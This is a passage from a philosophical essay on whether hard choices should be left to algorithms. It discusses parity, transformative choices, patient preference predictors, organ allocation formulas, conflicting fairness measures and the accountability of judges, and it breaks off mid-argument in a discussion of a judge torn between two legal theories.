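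One objection is that in the second case the machine is the author of her decision. Villiger replies that the text becomes a reason only when she recognises it as one and makes it her own. He cites a similar argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues about doctors and patients who use language models to think through a treatment. They hold that a reason's origin doesn't matter as long as people can evaluate it and reach their own conclusion.

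This seems right, since people adopt reasons from novels, teachers and friends all the time. But adopting a reason is hard to distinguish from giving in to a persuasive one. If the model writes three moving paragraphs for medicine and one flat sentence for philosophy, the person may sincerely feel that she has found her own reason, even if she has only been persuaded. A model that argued equally well for both careers, or asked her questions before offering any reasons, would give her a better chance of finding her own.

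A machine can help in this way only if it identifies the choice as hard, and Villiger agrees with Wang that behaviour may not reveal this. If someone committed to tennis when it was on a par with football, a machine that learned from her choices might recommend tennis as better suited to her, even though she could have committed to either.

Villiger suggests programming machines to look for three signs of parity: the options' values differ in kind, neither option is at least as good in every respect, and several explanations fit the data equally well. The first two are not enough, because they also fit Wang's choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. The machine would therefore have to rely mostly on the third, which could also result from a mere lack of data.

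### Choices that change the chooser

Villiger treats decisions such as whether to have a child separately. He follows the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls them transformative choices. In Paul's view, people can't know what being a parent is like until they become one, so they can't know how much value it would have for them. Parenthood may also change what they value, as when someone who loves parties comes to prefer evenings at home with the family.

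In a hard choice, a person may know all about her options and still find neither better. In a transformative choice, such as whether to have a child, she lacks knowledge that she can get only by going through the experience. Villiger considers and rejects several ways of giving transformative choices to machines, which might seem better suited to these than to hard choices because they could learn from millions of parents.

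**Predicting value.** Decision theorists measure value in units of utility, and a utility scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero or unit. If parenthood scores 40 on a parent's scale, that score can't be converted to the chooser's scale unless the two scales share at least two reference points. Suppose an evening out scores 10 on the parent's scale and 0 on the chooser's, and a month's holiday scores 30 on the parent's and 1 on the chooser's. If each is worth the same to both people, the parent's 40 becomes (40 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 1.5 on the chooser's scale. According to Villiger, such reference points do not seem to exist, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that an evening out is worth the same to two people. Verbal ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently.

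A machine could infer people's preferences from their choices without considering their values. But people who decide to have children don't know whether doing so is best for them, so their choices are poor evidence that it is.

A machine could use personal data, such as how many baby videos someone watches or what she writes about children in her diary, to predict how much she would value parenthood. Villiger replies that this information is useless without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. If the generalisation is based on data about other people, the prediction reflects their values. If it is based on her own past, it doesn't cover parenthood, because she has never experienced it.

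**Simulating the future self.** Someone deciding whether to have a child could talk to a "digital twin", a language model trained on her data and altered to behave as if she had become a parent. Villiger doubts that this would acquaint her with her future self any better than talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

Even if all these predictions were accurate, she would still have to decide how to weigh her present preferences against those she would have as a parent. Villiger regards this as a question about what people ought to do, which more data can't answer.

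He is persuasive about the weights but too strict about the evidence. If 95% of people very like her were unhappy as parents, she would have reason to hesitate, even though the figure describes other people's experience. The more serious difficulty is that becoming a parent may change how people judge parenthood. Parents who love their children may be unable to wish they had never had them, and people without children may be just as content with their lives. Both groups could describe their experience honestly and accurately, and she would still have no neutral standpoint from which to choose.

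### Conflicting values and the first person

Queloz gives a reason for people to make their own hard choices that does not depend on the idea that they can create reasons by an act of will. He begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who suggested in 2024 that AI models could overcome errors in their training data because true statements form a connected web. Queloz agrees that true statements are connected in this way in subjects like geography. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a model that lacks one of these facts can work it out from the other.

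Values may not fit together the way facts do. Perhaps a woman ought to tell a friend the truth and also ought to spare his feelings, and can't do both. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong, but both of her obligations may be real, and the one she overrides may still hold and leave her with regret. If so, a model can't rely on consistency to correct its picture of human values or fill the gaps in it.

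When values conflict, someone must judge which matters more in the situation. Queloz examines Kaleido, a program that Sorensen and colleagues designed to represent conflicting values. Given a case such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates 100 considerations, removes the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and gives each of the rest a relevance score from 0 to 1. The score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention the value in such a case. A better program might predict what people would find relevant, but Queloz says that even an accurate prediction would not determine what is most important to the person who has to act.

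His explanation is that "What should I do?" can be two questions. The first is what the relevant considerations recommend, which a friend or a machine can answer. The second is whether to do what they recommend, which a person still has to decide once she knows the answer to the first. This second question doesn't arise for beliefs about geography, because everyone should believe the same thing about where Paris is. But when a man concludes that he should become a philosopher, he doesn't infer it from a rule that everyone should.

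Queloz concedes that the second question would remain even if values never conflicted. It also arises in easy choices, where people happily follow expert advice, so it can't by itself be a reason to avoid relying on machines. Conflict between values increases the need for judgements about what matters most to the chooser. People therefore have more reason to make their own decisions about careers and relationships, where such judgements differ between people, than about matters where most people care about the same thing.

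Queloz also disagrees with Chang about what happens when someone decides. He suggests that a person can experience the decision as a discovery about herself, and insists that only she can make it. That is hard to accept if her priorities were fixed before she deliberated, since close friends sometimes recognize a person's priorities before she does, and a machine with access to years of her messages might too. Queloz allows that her priorities may instead take shape only while she deliberates. In that case, a machine that decided for her would leave her with nothing to discover. His argument is therefore strongest where deliberation forms a person's priorities, which brings it close to Wang's account of resolving a hard choice.

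### Authenticity

Being true to oneself can also be a reason not to delegate a decision. Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* adopts David Brink's definition, on which people act authentically when they act on ideals they sincerely accept, on reflection, at the time. Karlan distinguishes this from autonomy, which requires people to choose freely and rationally. If someone who values the academic life freely becomes a corporate lawyer for the money, her choice is autonomous but inauthentic.

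Algorithms can lead people to act inauthentically without realising it. Karlan imagines Hallie, a hiring manager who is committed to treating applicants fairly. She receives more than 250 applications, uses a program to reduce them to 15, interviews six people and hires someone who does well. If the program favoured applicants with male, white-sounding names, she has acted against her commitment to fairness, although she could not tell this from the result. The same could happen to a graduate student who decides to leave philosophy for law after reading what search engines and social media feeds show her.

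This is a good reason to be wary of programs that nobody can inspect, but it doesn't show that people should make hard choices themselves. A program that matched Hallie's values would remove the problem. And in many hard choices, both options fit the person's ideals. Sartre's student cared about his mother and about France, so he could have been true to himself whether he stayed or left. Karlan notes that commitments can favour two incompatible options, but sets such cases aside.

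Authenticity in Karlan's sense therefore rules out some options but doesn't settle which of the rest to pick. The case for people making the final choice themselves requires something more like Queloz's version, in which the decision should also express who the person is or has become. This requirement is weak when the choice has little to do with who the person is. As Karlan says, someone who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla usually isn't acting on a commitment.

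### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia often can't make their own choices, so someone else must decide about treatments such as resuscitation. Many of these decisions are hard because they may involve weighing a longer life against a better one.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains the principle of "substituted judgment", which guides such decisions in many places. The decision-maker tries to make the choice the patient would have made if she had been able to. An advance directive, a document recording the patient's wishes, can help. But *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write one, and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

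The decision then usually falls to a relative, called a surrogate. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged patients' wishes about a third of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which seems too harsh. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* claims more narrowly that the decisions of friends, estranged relatives and court-appointed surrogates are often no better than chance. Surrogates' own values may also influence their decisions. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

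Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a software alternative, the patient preference predictor, in 2014, though *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds and the treatments they would want, then use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would have wanted. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group. In response, Brian Earp and others proposed a *personalised* predictor, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, records and other writing.

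The best direct evidence comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which describes the first working predictor based on machine learning. The predictor used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

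That accuracy still means a wrong answer for about three people in ten. How impressive it is also depends on how people's answers were divided. If 65% of a group wanted resuscitation, a program that answered "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time. The comparison with partners is more informative, because doctors would often ask them.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who defend the proposal, cite a more encouraging figure in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. A language model personalised with interview data predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart. But those questions were not about medical treatment, and Earp and colleagues have not yet finished and tested their own detailed prototype.

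Their proposal has drawn more than a dozen published replies. Critics say that language models give inconsistent answers, that people present a polished version of themselves on social media, that using private messages invades patients' privacy, and that families could suffer if software took over their role. Two critics, Starke and Jox, doubt that a model can understand the reasons behind a patient's wishes, although they also helped to develop the Swiss predictor. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects personalised predictors altogether and proposes a different AI tool.

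Earp and colleagues reply that the software should be compared with surrogates, who also misunderstand patients and may be under great stress. They would normally use it alongside relatives and doctors. They add that the software could show people evidence to assess, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. These replies are convincing when the patient had a clear wish that nobody can now recall. But the predictions are hard to check, because the patient can't say whether they are right. Researchers can instead test the software on healthy people's answers to imaginary cases, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

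Prediction is more problematic when the choice would have been hard for the patient herself. In a post on a BMJ blog, developers of a tool for resuscitation decisions say it was difficult to decide whether it should predict the decision on a patient's record, the decision the patient would have wanted, or the one that patient and doctor would probably have reached together. These may be the same for someone with firm views, but a patient who would have made up her mind only while talking to her doctor may have had no earlier preference to predict.

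If her options were on a par, the software can at best predict which one she would have committed to. An estimate of 52% might mean that she would have been torn, or only that the software has little information about her. A useful predictor would distinguish these cases and report when it had no good evidence of a preference, so that doctors and relatives would not mistake a near-even guess for her wish.

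The argument from commitment gives no reason to prefer a relative to the software here, because a daughter can't commit on her father's behalf any more than a program can. There may be other reasons to let her decide, such as their relationship, her knowledge of him, or his trust in her. She can also commit herself to caring for him if he survives, which the software can't do, and that commitment may make one of the options better for him.

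The most promising use of the software may be before patients lose the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that it could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. The patient could then notice which choices are hard for her and commit to an answer, though she might still not foresee the situation that arises.

According to Villiger, Schwan has suggested that a personalised predictor might help to justify overruling patients who can still decide, when their decisions go against their more fundamental commitments. Evidence of such a conflict could be a good reason to ask a patient whether she has understood her options, but it would be a poor reason to overrule her in a hard choice. She may be making a new commitment, and a record of her old ones can't show that the new one is a mistake.

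## Choices settled in advance by weights and definitions

People can settle many cases in advance by fixing a policy, whereas a patient who decides about her own treatment settles only one. When a liver from a dead donor becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the waiting patients by a fixed policy, and the liver goes to the highest-ranked patient for whom it is accepted. The ranking takes no deliberation because people have already decided how much each consideration counts.

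Doctors measure how urgently patients need a liver with a number called the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which is higher for sicker patients. Sending livers further lets them reach sicker patients, but long journeys can damage the organ and cost more. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, describe a scheme that ranks most patients by

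MELD score − λ × distance from the donor's hospital,

where λ is a number that policymakers choose beforehand. Suppose a nearby patient has a MELD score of 25 and is 50 nautical miles away, while a distant patient has a score of 33 and is 450 miles away. If λ is 0.01, the nearby patient gets 24.5 points and the distant one 28.5, so the distant patient comes first. If λ is 0.03, they get 23.5 and 19.5, and the nearby patient comes first.

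A surgeon might find it hard to weigh the distant patient's greater need against the longer journey, but the computer gives each patient a single score, so it always ranks them. If there is a hard choice here, people made it when they chose the weight λ.

### Consulting people about a case or about a rule

People can take part in such decisions at two levels. Case-level consultation means asking someone about a particular case, such as which of two patients should get a liver. Rule-level consultation means asking about the policy that decides all the cases, such as the value of λ. Wang similarly distinguishes "first-order" decisions, which an allocation rule makes, from the "second-order" choice among rules. Chang's parity model combines the two levels, because a committee's answer about one case also changes the rule.

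There are good reasons to consult people about the rule for allocating livers rather than about each case. A committee can't deliberate for long while an organ deteriorates, and two equally sick patients should have the same chance whichever doctor is on duty. Some considerations also barely show up in a single case, such as unequal access to livers across the country, which can build up over thousands of offers.

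Rules are weak because nobody foresees every case. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the example of Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, who saw a picture of a white family with a Black child, captioned to imply that the child was a pet. She couldn't persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that came from combining a picture with a caption. Consulting more people about the rules would have helped only if one of them had thought of such a case.

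Liver allocation has included some case-by-case judgement. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, explain that a National Liver Review Board assigned extra points to patients with liver cancer. They suggest that policymakers could write the criteria for these points into the score, which would be more transparent but leave less room for patients who don't fit the criteria.

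### What simulations can settle

Bertsimas and colleagues carried out the liver study that Wang uses to illustrate undominated options. They simulated policies from seven schemes. Some schemes divided the country into districts, others drew circles around the donor's hospital, and others used the formula with λ. The team replayed records of patients and organs from 2010 and 2011 under each policy and averaged the results of 20 runs. They plotted the outcomes against one another as curves so policymakers could see the trade-offs they had to choose between.

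The team measured one of the outcomes, regional inequality, by how much the typical MELD score at transplant varied between areas. If patients typically get a liver at a score of 24 in one area and 32 in another, patients in the second area have to become sicker before they get one. The variance of these two figures is 16, and it would fall to 0 if both were 28.

That is only one way to measure inequality. Kasiske and colleagues think it may be better to compare how quickly patients with similar scores get transplants in different areas. They also argue that a policy should be fair to individual patients, not to regions. Opponents of wider sharing had complained that it would move livers from poor rural areas to rich cities. Kasiske and colleagues reply that not everyone in a poor area is poor. So before anyone can choose a point on the curve, someone has to choose which measure of inequality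 to plot, and that choice depends on a view of what fairness requires.

Some questions that look like conflicts of value have good answers. Bertsimas's team used machine learning to predict which patients would die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. In simulations, ranking patients by this prediction instead of MELD reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year, because it measured urgency better. Nobody had to decide that urgency mattered more. But Kasiske and colleagues wondered whether doctors and patients would accept a "black box".

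*Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* tested a new weighted score against the existing policy. Over three simulated years, deaths fell from 7,771 to 7,679, the average distance livers travelled fell from 273 to 264 nautical miles, and other measures hardly changed. Policymakers don't face a hard choice over a change like that. They may face one only when they can't reduce deaths further without making something else worse.

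Even then, the choice may not be hard in Chang's sense. Wang argues that options can be undominated and still be clearly ranked. Suppose policy X would lead to 20 fewer deaths a year than policy Y but more regional inequality. Someone who thinks the lives matter far more should choose X. Someone who thinks neither policy is better, and would still think so if Y caused one fewer death, may be facing a hard choice.

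She may also doubt the figures. In 2013 the United States began sharing livers more widely for patients with MELD scores of 35 or more. A simulator had predicted that their transplant rate would rise from 862 to 1,258 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, and it rose from 1,086 to 1,478. Kasiske and colleagues conclude that the simulator reliably predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Their own figures suggest that it can get the direction wrong too. For status 1A patients, who get the highest priority, the simulator predicted that the death rate would rise from 458 to 502, but it fell from 542 to 396. A simulated difference of 20 deaths might therefore not be real.

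### What American policy has done since

In December 2018, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, approved a plan for all organs called continuous distribution. According to OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*, the plan would replace hard boundaries with a score that adds up points for factors such as urgency and efficiency.

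Livers first got a different policy, in which "acuity circles" around the donor's hospital replaced the old regional boundaries in February 2020. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* reports the criticism that the circles don't account for how many people live inside them. A circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia covers the whole mid-Atlantic region, while the same circle around Salt Lake City is mostly thinly populated. One of the schemes that Bertsimas and colleagues simulated had avoided this problem by drawing larger circles where there were fewer patients.

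Lungs were the first organ to move to continuous distribution, on 9 March 2023. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe how a committee designed the score. It adds up weighted points for five things:

1. how long the patient would probably live with a transplant;
2. how soon the patient would probably die without one;
3. how efficiently doctors could get the organ to the patient;
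4. whether the patient's blood type, height or immune system makes a match harder to find;
5. whether the patient is a child or has been a living donor.

Papalexopoulos and colleagues say that people usually agree on what to include in such a score but argue about the weights. They predicted that the new policy would prevent 62 waiting-list deaths a year. In an independent simulation, the figure was 87.

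They also built software that made it easier to consult people about the weights. Committees used to propose a policy, wait for a simulation, and try again. The kidney policy took a decade and more than 30 simulated options. With the new software, a committee could name the results it wanted and quickly see which weights would come closest to producing them.

This fits an argument that Narayanan takes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote in 1959 that officials can't say in the abstract how much security they would give up for freedom. They find out what they value by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom was right, asking the public to put a number on λ will produce poor answers, and it is better to show people the results of different values. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes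 heart transplant policies by such results, including how many patients survive a year on the waiting list and how many disadvantaged patients get a transplant.

The liver committee had also begun consulting people about the rule. OPTN (2023) reported the results of an exercise in which people ranked priorities, and asked for comments on urgency, survival and geographic equity. But in July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, told it to pause work on continuous distribution. OPTN (2025) reports that committee members worried about losing momentum and learned that the work had not been cancelled.

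According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the agency first wanted the network to deal with allocation "out of sequence", in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient in the ranking. In March 2026 a working group was only starting to plan its response, with recommendations expected in April (OPTN, 2026). People who skip the ranking may have good reasons, such as an organ that will soon be unusable. But each time they do, their judgement about one case overrides priorities that patients, doctors and the public spent years discussing.

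### Fairness measures that conflict

Designers can also settle a hard choice through a definition. Suppose a program flags defendants it predicts will commit another crime, and its designers want it to be fair to two groups of 400 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| People the program flags | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 150 | 75 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 75% | 75% |
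| Share of reoffenders the program flags | 75% | 75% |
| Share of non-reoffenders the program flags | 50 of 200 (25%) | 25 of 300 (8.3%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2. The program flags twice as many people in Group 1, so it makes twice as many wrong flags there, and Group 1 has fewer non-reoffenders than Group 2.

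In 2016, as Narayanan recounts, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. But COMPAS met another standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in both groups.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that such conflicts are nearly unavoidable. Their theorem is about programs that give each person a risk score from 0 to 1, and it involves three conditions:

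1. *Calibration within groups.* In each group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend equals that score. For example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend.
2. *Balance for the negative class.* People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. *Balance for the positive class.* People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a program can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that a program can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The last two conditions are about the people who turn out to belong to each class, whatever the program predicted. Goodman, who relies on the theorem, describes them as if they were about the people a program recommends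 or rejects.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do. If the program meets conditions 2 and 3, x and y are the same in both groups. If it is also calibrated, the average score in each group equals the share of the group who reoffend. With the rates from the table, this gives

Group 1: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so y = 1 − x

Group 2: 0.75x + 0.25y = 0.25, so y = 1 − 3x.

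Both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone who reoffends then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so the program never makes a mistake.

### Are the fairness measures on a par?

Goodman concludes from this conflict that choosing a measure of fairness is a hard choice, because some measures are on a par with respect to fairness. This doesn't follow, because the theorem shows only that designers usually have to give something up, which is true of most easy choices too.

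One measure may be best for a given purpose. If a court uses the flags to decide whom to jail before trial, a wrong flag can take away someone's freedom, so there is a strong case for comparing how often the program wrongly flags each group. If a charity uses the same flags to offer free job training, a wrong flag does little harm, and it matters more whether the charity reaches the same share of likely reoffenders in each group.

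Designers choose between programs as well as definitions. They could equalize the rates of wrong flags in the table by flagging another 50 non-reoffenders in Group 2, which would raise that group's rate to 25%. The program would then do better by one measure of fairness, but few people would find it hard to reject the change, because it would make 50 people in Group 2 worse off and nobody in Group 1 better off.

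Goodman also argues that fairness is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested concept". People disagree about how to apply such a concept, with respectable arguments on each side, and no argument can settle the disagreement. This explains why the debate continues, but it does not show that the choice is hard, because two people who disagree may each find it easy.

The small improvement argument would support Goodman better. Suppose someone compares two programs, one whose flags are equally reliable in both groups and one that wrongly flags both groups at the same rate, and judges that neither is fairer. The second program is then changed so that it wrongly flags one fewer person in each group. If she thinks it is fairer than it was, but still no fairer than the first program, the two programs are unranked for her, unless she is just unsure. Many people would probably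 answer this way, so Goodman may well be right about some pairs of programs.

If he is, he thinks people must commit to one conception of fairness, which engineers can then build into the system. This is rule-level consultation, so once people have made that commitment, his argument gives no reason to stop a machine from deciding every case.

Often nobody chooses a definition of fairness. Goodman suspects that research on fair algorithms has had little effect because organisations are reluctant to commit to a definition unless the law requires it. Narayanan warns that the choice may fall to the technologists who build the model, and that the worst outcome is for them to choose whatever is technically convenient. In Chang's terms, a team that uses a measure because it is the software's default has drifted into a view of fairness.

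### Can an algorithm be fair at all?

Narayanan doubts that we can learn much about fairness from these measures. A program's error rates are statistical facts about one part of an institution, and he thinks calling the program fair based on them is "effectively a category error". Only the whole system, including the people who use the program and the purpose they use it for, can be fair or unfair.

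He asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have used it to help decide whether to jail people for crimes they had not committed, and some philosophers and lawyers consider that unjust whoever the defendant is.

Fair error rates can also lead to unequal results. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for deciding on bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than judges.

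The hiring program Retorio gave a job candidate a much higher score after reporters edited a bookshelf into the background of the same video. Companies that sell hiring software often advertise that it has passed an audit for bias, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance. A program that scored everyone at random would treat groups alike on average but would still be a bad way to choose employees.

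These examples show that good error rates aren't enough to make a system fair, but error rates can still reveal that it is unfair. Narayanan partly accepts this, since he regards fairness measures as diagnostic tools that can alert people to discrimination. Looking at the whole system also doesn't remove the choice between values, because someone still has to decide how likely a defendant must be to commit a serious crime before a court may jail him.

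To study that choice, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. People thought even short periods in jail were so bad that, on Stevenson and Mayson's reckoning, a court could justify detaining only someone with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and no existing program could identify such people. Liberty and safety have no common unit, but people could still compare them. If these answers are a good guide, detaining people based on existing scores is clearly worse than releasing them, so it isn't a hard choice.

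When scholars can't settle a question of values, Narayanan thinks it belongs to democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. In 2016, reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan calls a policy based purely on cost unjust, but thinks the public has to decide how much inequality is acceptable and how far a company should make up for past injustice. His reason is that people will resist a standard they don't accept, however well philosophers defend it. That is a good reason to persuade the public, but it doesn't show that the public is right, since a majority may be happy with a policy that treats a minority unfairly.

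Narayanan also says that the use of algorithms in organ allocation has favoured saving the most lives or years of life over considerations such as what patients deserve, apparently without much public awareness. The network published its proposals and invited comments, but few people who may one day need a liver are likely to have read the proposals, so even an open consultation can leave most of the public unaware of the choice.

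### When to hear the people affected

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz propose that developers set up channels for affected people to help shape a system at several stages. They distinguish three parts of a system's specification, which correspond roughly to designing, training and deploying it. Liver allocation can illustrate each part.

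1. *Featurization* concerns what the system represents. The network did not collect data on patients' household income when Kasiske and colleagues wrote, so no policy could take it into account. Patients could have objected to this at the design stage.
2. *Optimization* concerns what counts as doing the task well. Here people could discuss λ, or whether to count lives saved or years of life gained.
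3. *Integration* concerns how people oversee the system once it is working. Patients near Salt Lake City could report that the circles gave them access to few donors, and ask for a change.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz give a reason not to leave these questions to a machine that learns what people value. Sometimes a standard already exists but the machine hasn't learned it. They call this normative uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. In other cases, which they call normative indeterminacy, people have not yet agreed on a standard, so the machine has none to learn. They also think that values such as safety emerge from the way a system's parts and users interact, so people can't fully specify them beforehand.

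The timing of consultation matters because each stage limits the next. If developers consult people only after training, those people can choose only between versions built on the same data. People consulted only at the beginning have to judge a system before seeing its results, which Lindblom thought people do badly. Developers can avoid both problems by consulting people at each stage.

Consulting people does not ensure that anyone acts on what they say. In a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups complained about a decision on lung policy. The lung committee, which includes clinicians and community representatives, had made unanimous recommendations, which "appear to have been overridden". The groups asked the decision-makers to explain how they had used the committee's advice. Developers who consult people could promise such an explanation from the start.

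Consultation also takes time, during which the old rule stays in force. More than six years passed between the approval of continuous distribution and the order to pause it, and livers had still not moved to the new system. If the simulation is right, the weighted score that reduced simulated deaths by 92 over three years would save about 31 lives a year. When a new policy is better in almost every respect, there is little to decide, and more patients die during a long consultation. The time is better spent on policies that would save some patients but harm others.

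## Hard choices made by governments and courts

Officials who decide how far a donated liver may travel are choosing for strangers. Similarly, when a judge commits to deterrence, someone else serves the sentence. Sartre's student could commit himself to fighting for France or to staying with his mother because it was his own life. Chang's theory explains how a person can create reasons for herself by an act of will, but not how an official could create a reason that a prisoner has to accept.

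Kozlovski applies the theory to groups as well as individuals. He thinks people shape their own lives through hard choices, and he says the same of societies that have to decide whose needs come first. But some members of a society have to make that choice for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers see the two problems as alike, since a person must combine several values into one decision and a society must combine its members' preferences. The comparison is weakest when it comes to who bears the loss. A woman who gives up salary for more interesting work bears the loss and enjoys the gain herself, but when a health service puts the worst-off patients first, other patients bear the loss. They can fairly ask what gave anyone the right to impose it on them.

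Defenders of human decisions reply that citizens have authorised particular people to settle such questions, and that those people can answer for their choices. They add that anyone the state judges deserves to be judged by someone who can understand their case.

### Authority to settle a conflict of values

A doctor can justify a prescription by showing that it was the right drug. An official who makes a hard choice can't justify it this way, because no option was best. She needs another justification, such as that citizens gave her the job of deciding. Legislators get their authority from elections and judges get theirs from a constitution, but nobody has given such authority to a program or the company that sold it.

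In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) makes a similar point about law in general. He calls problems such as bias and secrecy "easy" because people can at least imagine what would solve them. The "hard" problem is whether law written by AI could have the legitimacy of law written by people, even if the two texts were identical. Avery suggests that patients don't mind whether a person or a machine performs an operation, so long as it meets the right standards, but the authority of law may depend on people taking part in deliberation and reason-giving.

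The main objection is that people with authority can delegate it. Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies, and they could adopt a rule as easily as they appoint an official. If a parliament enacts a formula for ranking applicants for public housing, a computer that applies the formula carries out parliament's decision, much as a speed camera does.

This objection refutes the claim that an authorised person must decide every case, but not the weaker claim that someone with authority must settle the conflict of values at some point. Governments can easily fail to meet even the weaker requirement. A housing department that buys a program and keeps its default weights may end up favouring large families over disabled people who live alone, although no elected official ever considered whether it should.

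Richard Pildes and Elizabeth Anderson give a reason not to let a machine work out the public's priorities from a survey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they doubt that people come to politics with their preferences already in order, because values conflict within each person as well as between people. They think people need to take part in democratic institutions to work out what they want collectively. If that is right, a survey would be taken before the priorities it was meant to measure had formed. This argument supports parliaments, juries and public hearings, but it gives little support to having a civil servant decide housing claims alone.

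### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, asks what people would lose if machines replaced judges. He argues that a human judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to each decision as a correct application of it. She could have reflected on any of these commitments and rejected it, so she can take responsibility for them and the parties can hold her to account. Tasioulas thinks this has value even for the losing side, and that it partly explains why people want a court hearing when they expect to lose. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would herself prefer an algorithm but reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that the judge might make more errors.

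Answerability seems especially important in a hard choice. An official who applied a clear rule can refer a complainant to it, but if the rule left the matter open, she can only say that she made a choice and explain her reasons.

Defenders of algorithmic decisions reply that people already answer for them, because someone selected the data, tested the program and decided to use it. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important, but thinks it describes a different kind of responsibility from that of a judge, who answers to one person for one decision. Designers answer to everyone the system affects, for a policy whose results they often didn't foresee.

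The difference is real, but people don't always need the kind of responsibility a judge has. Suppose a family misses out on a flat because the housing formula gives more weight to disability than to overcrowding. The people who chose the weights can explain that decision, but a clerk who applied them can't. Having the clerk answer directly for the outcome matters most when the rule left the clerk something to decide.

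Scholars also disagree about whether judges give the explanations that people want from machines. Tasioulas wants the reasons a court announces to be the reasons that produced its decision. He mentions a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, so its mostly correct answers rested on irrelevant grounds. Another program, Lex Machina, predicts the results of American patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would be satisfied if a machine produced good arguments for its rulings, however it had reached them, but Tasioulas calls such after-the-fact arguments a kind of fool's gold.

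Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that conscientious human judges fail this test too. Cox imagines a Judge Mann who must rule for either Primo or Turner and is torn between two theories of what judges should do:

1. One theory supports Primo, and the other supports Turner. Each implies that the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake.
2. Judge Mann finds the theories equally credible, so it is rational for him to toss a coin. It favours Turner.
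3. He can't give the coin toss as his reason, because both theories imply that the case has a clear answer. An opinion based on a coin toss would be wrong according to either.
4. He therefore publishes the usual legal arguments for Turner, which are not what decided the case.

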